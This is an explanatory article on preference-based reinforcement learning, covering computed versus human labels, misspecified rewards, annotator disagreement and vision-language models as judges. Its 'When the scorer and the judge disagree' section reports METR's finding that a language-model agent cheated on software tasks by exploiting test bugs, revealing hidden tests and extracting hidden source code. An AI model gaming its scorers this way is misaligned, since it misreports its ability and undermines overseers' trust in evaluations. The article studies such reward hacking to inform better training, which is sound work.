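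If a program labels 1,000 pairs and exactly 100 of them compare a shortcut through the bed with a longer way round, it gets those 100 wrong and the other 900 right. A person who makes random mistakes on 10% of pairs also gets about 900 right. But that person's mistakes are spread over all the pairs, so about 90 of the 100 flower-bed labels are still correct. If several such people label one of these pairs independently, the chance that the majority is wrong falls quickly:

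| Labels for the same pair | People who err 10% of the time | Program with the missing term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 100% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 100% |

People can also make consistent mistakes. The annotators who rewarded hitting the ball in Pong shared a preference that taught the agent the wrong behavior. A majority vote wouldn't have helped, because averaging removes only errors that differ from one annotator to the next.

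Dropping close pairs or filtering out inconsistent labels wouldn't help either, because 8 metres is a clear margin and the labels all favour the shortcut. The rate of agreement with the owner can also be misleading. Once the robot has learned the shortcut, both clips in almost every new pair show it crossing the flower bed. Since both routes ruin the flowers, the owner also prefers the shorter one, and agreement rises towards 100% even though the robot tramples the bed on every delivery.

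### Faulty rewards in experiments

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for simulations of traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and the flying game Riverraid. They trained agents on these rewards and scored the agents on a "true" reward that represented the designer's aim. With five of the nine, larger neural networks did worse on the true reward. With four of those five, the agents' behaviour changed suddenly at a certain network size.

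In one traffic task, the aim was to shorten journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks let cars merge onto the highway. Larger networks stopped the merging cars altogether, because the cars already on the highway outnumbered them and could then drive faster.

As an invented example, suppose 20 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, the highway cars slow to 20 metres per second and the merging cars average 15. If the ramp cars stop, the highway cars drive at 25.

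| | Average speed | Average time to travel 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp cars merge | 19.5 m/s | 52 seconds |
| Ramp cars wait 10 minutes | 22.7 m/s | 91 seconds |

The second time counts only the wait for the ramp cars, so it is an underestimate. A scripted teacher that compares average speeds would label the blocked ramp as better. Pan and colleagues trained directly on the rewards, without pairs, but labels computed from those rewards would have the same faults.

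The kind of fault seems to matter. Four of the nine rewards measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and larger networks did worse with only one of these. The other five measured the wrong thing, left something out, or covered only part of the road network, and larger networks did worse with four of them. The distinction isn't clean, because with one of the wrongly weighted rewards, in Riverraid, longer training eventually lowered the true reward although larger networks hadn't. Most of the faulty rewards were strongly correlated with the true ones, which again shows that overall agreement guarantees little.

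Pan and colleagues introduced these faults on purpose, so five out of nine does not estimate how often ordinary rewards fail. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts writing rewards and found that they tend to judge how good each action is in each state, although the algorithm maximises the total. For example, a designer might give a robot 1 point for every step within a metre of its charging dock and 10 points for docking, which ends the episode. Both rules look sensible, but a robot that hovers beside the dock for 50 steps earns 50 points, while one that docks after 3 steps earns 13. A scripted teacher comparing the two episodes would prefer hovering.

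Booth and colleagues also found that designers can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings. This is a particular risk with computed labels if a designer tunes a reward on one algorithm, such as SAC, and then uses it to label pairs for another.

DeepMind (2020) attributes this kind of loophole-seeking to a badly specified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Switching from an algorithm that learns from rewards to one that learns from pairs therefore does not fix the cause.

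### When the scorer and the judge disagree

Language-model agents can also exploit the programs that score them. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model submitted intermediate solutions containing exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

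METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| no data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

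The first and last rows use the same attempts, but the estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 depending on whether a program accepts whatever passes the tests or a judge examines how the model passed them. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The suite is unreliable for horizons as long as 270 hours, and other evidence suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

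METR was measuring ability, not making preference labels, and a factor of 20 in the time horizon doesn't mean that 20 times as many labels would be wrong. But training methods for language-model agents often use scorers of this kind to label pairs. If one attempt copies the expected answer and another makes an honest effort and fails, a program that compares test results labels the copy as better, while METR's usual rule would count both as failures. If the honest attempt succeeds, the program scores the two equally, while METR's rule would score the honest one higher. A model trained on the program's labels would learn to rank cheating above honest failure and level with honest success.

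### Behaviour that nobody has scored

Sometimes there is no reward to compute labels from. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, by answering 900 comparison queries themselves in under an hour. They used 800 queries to teach another robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an agent in the racing game Enduro to stay level with other cars, which the game's score doesn't reward.

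Researchers later taught the one-legged robot to do two backflips per jump, using 300 human queries and a transformer reward model. The simple reward model failed because the robot's current position doesn't show how many times it has turned.

If a designer wrote a reward formula for a backflip that gave points for backward rotation, the robot might learn to roll along the floor, and the designer would then need to add terms for height and landing. People can recognise a good backflip without working out these terms.

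### People who want different things

A single reward also gives everyone the same ranking. Suppose two walking clips have scores between 0 and 1 for saving energy and for a regular gait. Clip E scores 0.9 and 0.4, while clip F scores 0.5 and 0.9. One user gives energy a weight of 0.8 and gait 0.2, and the other does the opposite:

| | Clip E | Clip F | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who wants to save energy | 0.80 | 0.58 | E |
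| User who wants a regular gait | 0.50 | 0.82 | F |
| Reward with equal weights | 0.65 | 0.70 | F |

Labels computed from the equal-weight reward are wrong for the first user, and better measurements of energy and gait wouldn't correct them.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, look for a compromise between one reward for everyone and one per person. Separate rewards need a lot of labels from each user, and a manufacturer may have to validate every resulting policy. For example, powered exoskeletons for medical use in the United States require clinical evaluation. Their method therefore sorts users into a few groups and fits one reward model to each:

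1. It assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's labels.
2. It refits each model mainly to its own users' labels, with a small weight on everyone else's so that small groups don't overfit.
3. It repeats both steps, then trains one policy per group.

They tested this with 30 simulated users, who each marked 50 or 100 clips as good or bad. With three or five groups and error-free labels, the group policies satisfied users better than a single shared policy or 30 individual ones, both on average across all users and on average across the least satisfied 30%. The advantage largely remained when the program altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

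The users were programs, each with its own weights for three features of the robot's movement, so the experiment doesn't show that real people fall into such groups. In effect, Kim and colleagues computed labels from 30 different rewards. Programs can represent people who disagree if somebody supplies a reward for each person, but the disagreement can't be inferred from a single reward.

### Adding human labels to a reward

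A designer who suspects that a reward is incomplete can fit a second reward to human labels and add the two:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{human}}$$

The weight λ can decide whether this works. Suppose the human reward model has correctly learned a 30-point penalty for crossing the flower bed. The direct route then totals −12 − 30λ, compared with −20 for the path. At λ = 0.2 the direct route still scores higher, at −18. The robot takes the path only if λ is above about 0.27. A program could compute labels from the combined reward, and with a large enough λ they would favor the path around the flowers.

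Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a simulated robot that drives around obstacles to a goal. People answered 350 queries and gave reasons for their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". Adding the human reward raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. In a separate comparison, the result depended on how they trained the human reward model:

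| Human reward model trained with | Success at λ = 0.1 | Success at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels only | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Labels and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Labels and a penalty on large or jumpy rewards | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Labels, reasons and the penalty | 78.3% | 73.3% |

Preference labels alone were no better than the task reward. The penalty, which contains no information about people's wishes, helped more than the reasons did. The task reward already penalised collisions and driving close to obstacles, so the human reward may mainly have made the same goals easier to learn. There is some evidence that people liked the version with labels and the penalty. Three raters who didn't know which policy was which chose it in 68% and 82% of comparisons at the two weights, and chose the version with labels alone in 33% and 23%.

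Another approach is to train a reward model on computed labels first, then adapt it with human ones. In 2022, Donald Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh proposed pretraining the model on earlier tasks, where labels are easy to get, so that it needs only a few human answers on a new task. The early tasks can teach the model which features of a scene tend to matter, such as the distance between a gripper and an object. But if none of their rewards covered flower beds, the model has to learn about them from the human answers. If 10% of the pairs show the problem, 20 randomly chosen human labels have a 12% chance of missing it. If only 1% do, the chance is 82%.

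The same arithmetic applies to checking a sample of computed labels against human ones. To have a 95% chance of including at least one affected pair, the sample needs 29 pairs if 10% are affected and 299 if 1% are. In the larger sample, a person who errs 10% of the time would disagree with the program on about 30 pairs by mistake, which would make the few real disagreements hard to pick out. Asking people for their reasons would help, because an answer like "it drove over the flowers" suggests a real disagreement. The sample should also include clips from before the robot learned the shortcut, since pairs in which both routes cross the flower bed can't show that people prefer routes that avoid it.

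### AI models as judges

A vision-language model, an AI model that takes in both images and text, can compare clips without a reward. It has been trained on a great deal of human writing and imagery, so although it makes mistakes, its labels may reflect wishes that the reward leaves out and nobody mentions, such as not wanting robots to drive over flowers.

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, gave Google's Gemini the first, middle and last images of two clips along with a description of the task. Gemini described and compared the clips, then chose one. On four simulated robot-arm tasks, the results in per cent were:

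| Task | Correct labels | Success, Gemini's labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 70 | 85 | 87 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 69 | 66 | 84 |
| Sliding a plate | 81 | 59 | 57 |
| Opening a safe door | 70 | 71 | 85 |

The average success rate was 70% with Gemini's labels, 78% with true labels and 52% when imitating the recorded attempts. Labelling 10,000 pairs took about 10 hours, so the method is useful when no reward exists. Newer models may produce more accurate labels.

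The test doesn't show whether Gemini's labels reflect people's unstated wishes, because the "true" labels came from the benchmark. The task descriptions also limited what Gemini could add. One description, "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", is a reward formula in words. A judge that applies it literally will overlook the same things as a program that measures the distance. With three images per clip, even a perceptive judge could also miss a cup that the arm knocked over between images.

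*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) combines a vision-language model with human labels. The model scores each image by how well it matches the task description, and a program adds up the scores to compare clips. (The printed formula favors the clip with the lower total, presumably by mistake.) Training on these labels alone failed on all five robot-arm tasks. The method therefore filters the labels as RIME does, but asks a person to label some of the pairs that RIME would discard, and uses the answers to adjust the vision-language model. With 1,000 human labels, it matched or beat PEBBLE with 2,000. After the vision-language model had been adapted to one task, a related task needed only 500. The paper doesn't identify the annotators, and researchers often use a scripted teacher on this benchmark, so the reduction in labels may not carry over to real people.

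Sending people only the uncertain pairs saves human labels when the program's errors are among those pairs. In the flower-bed example, the program gives the wrong choice a probability of 99.97%, and a reward model trained on its labels learns the same preference. The pair would count as reliable, so no person would see it. A designer who wants to find terms missing from the reward has to show people some of the pairs that the program labels with the most confidence.
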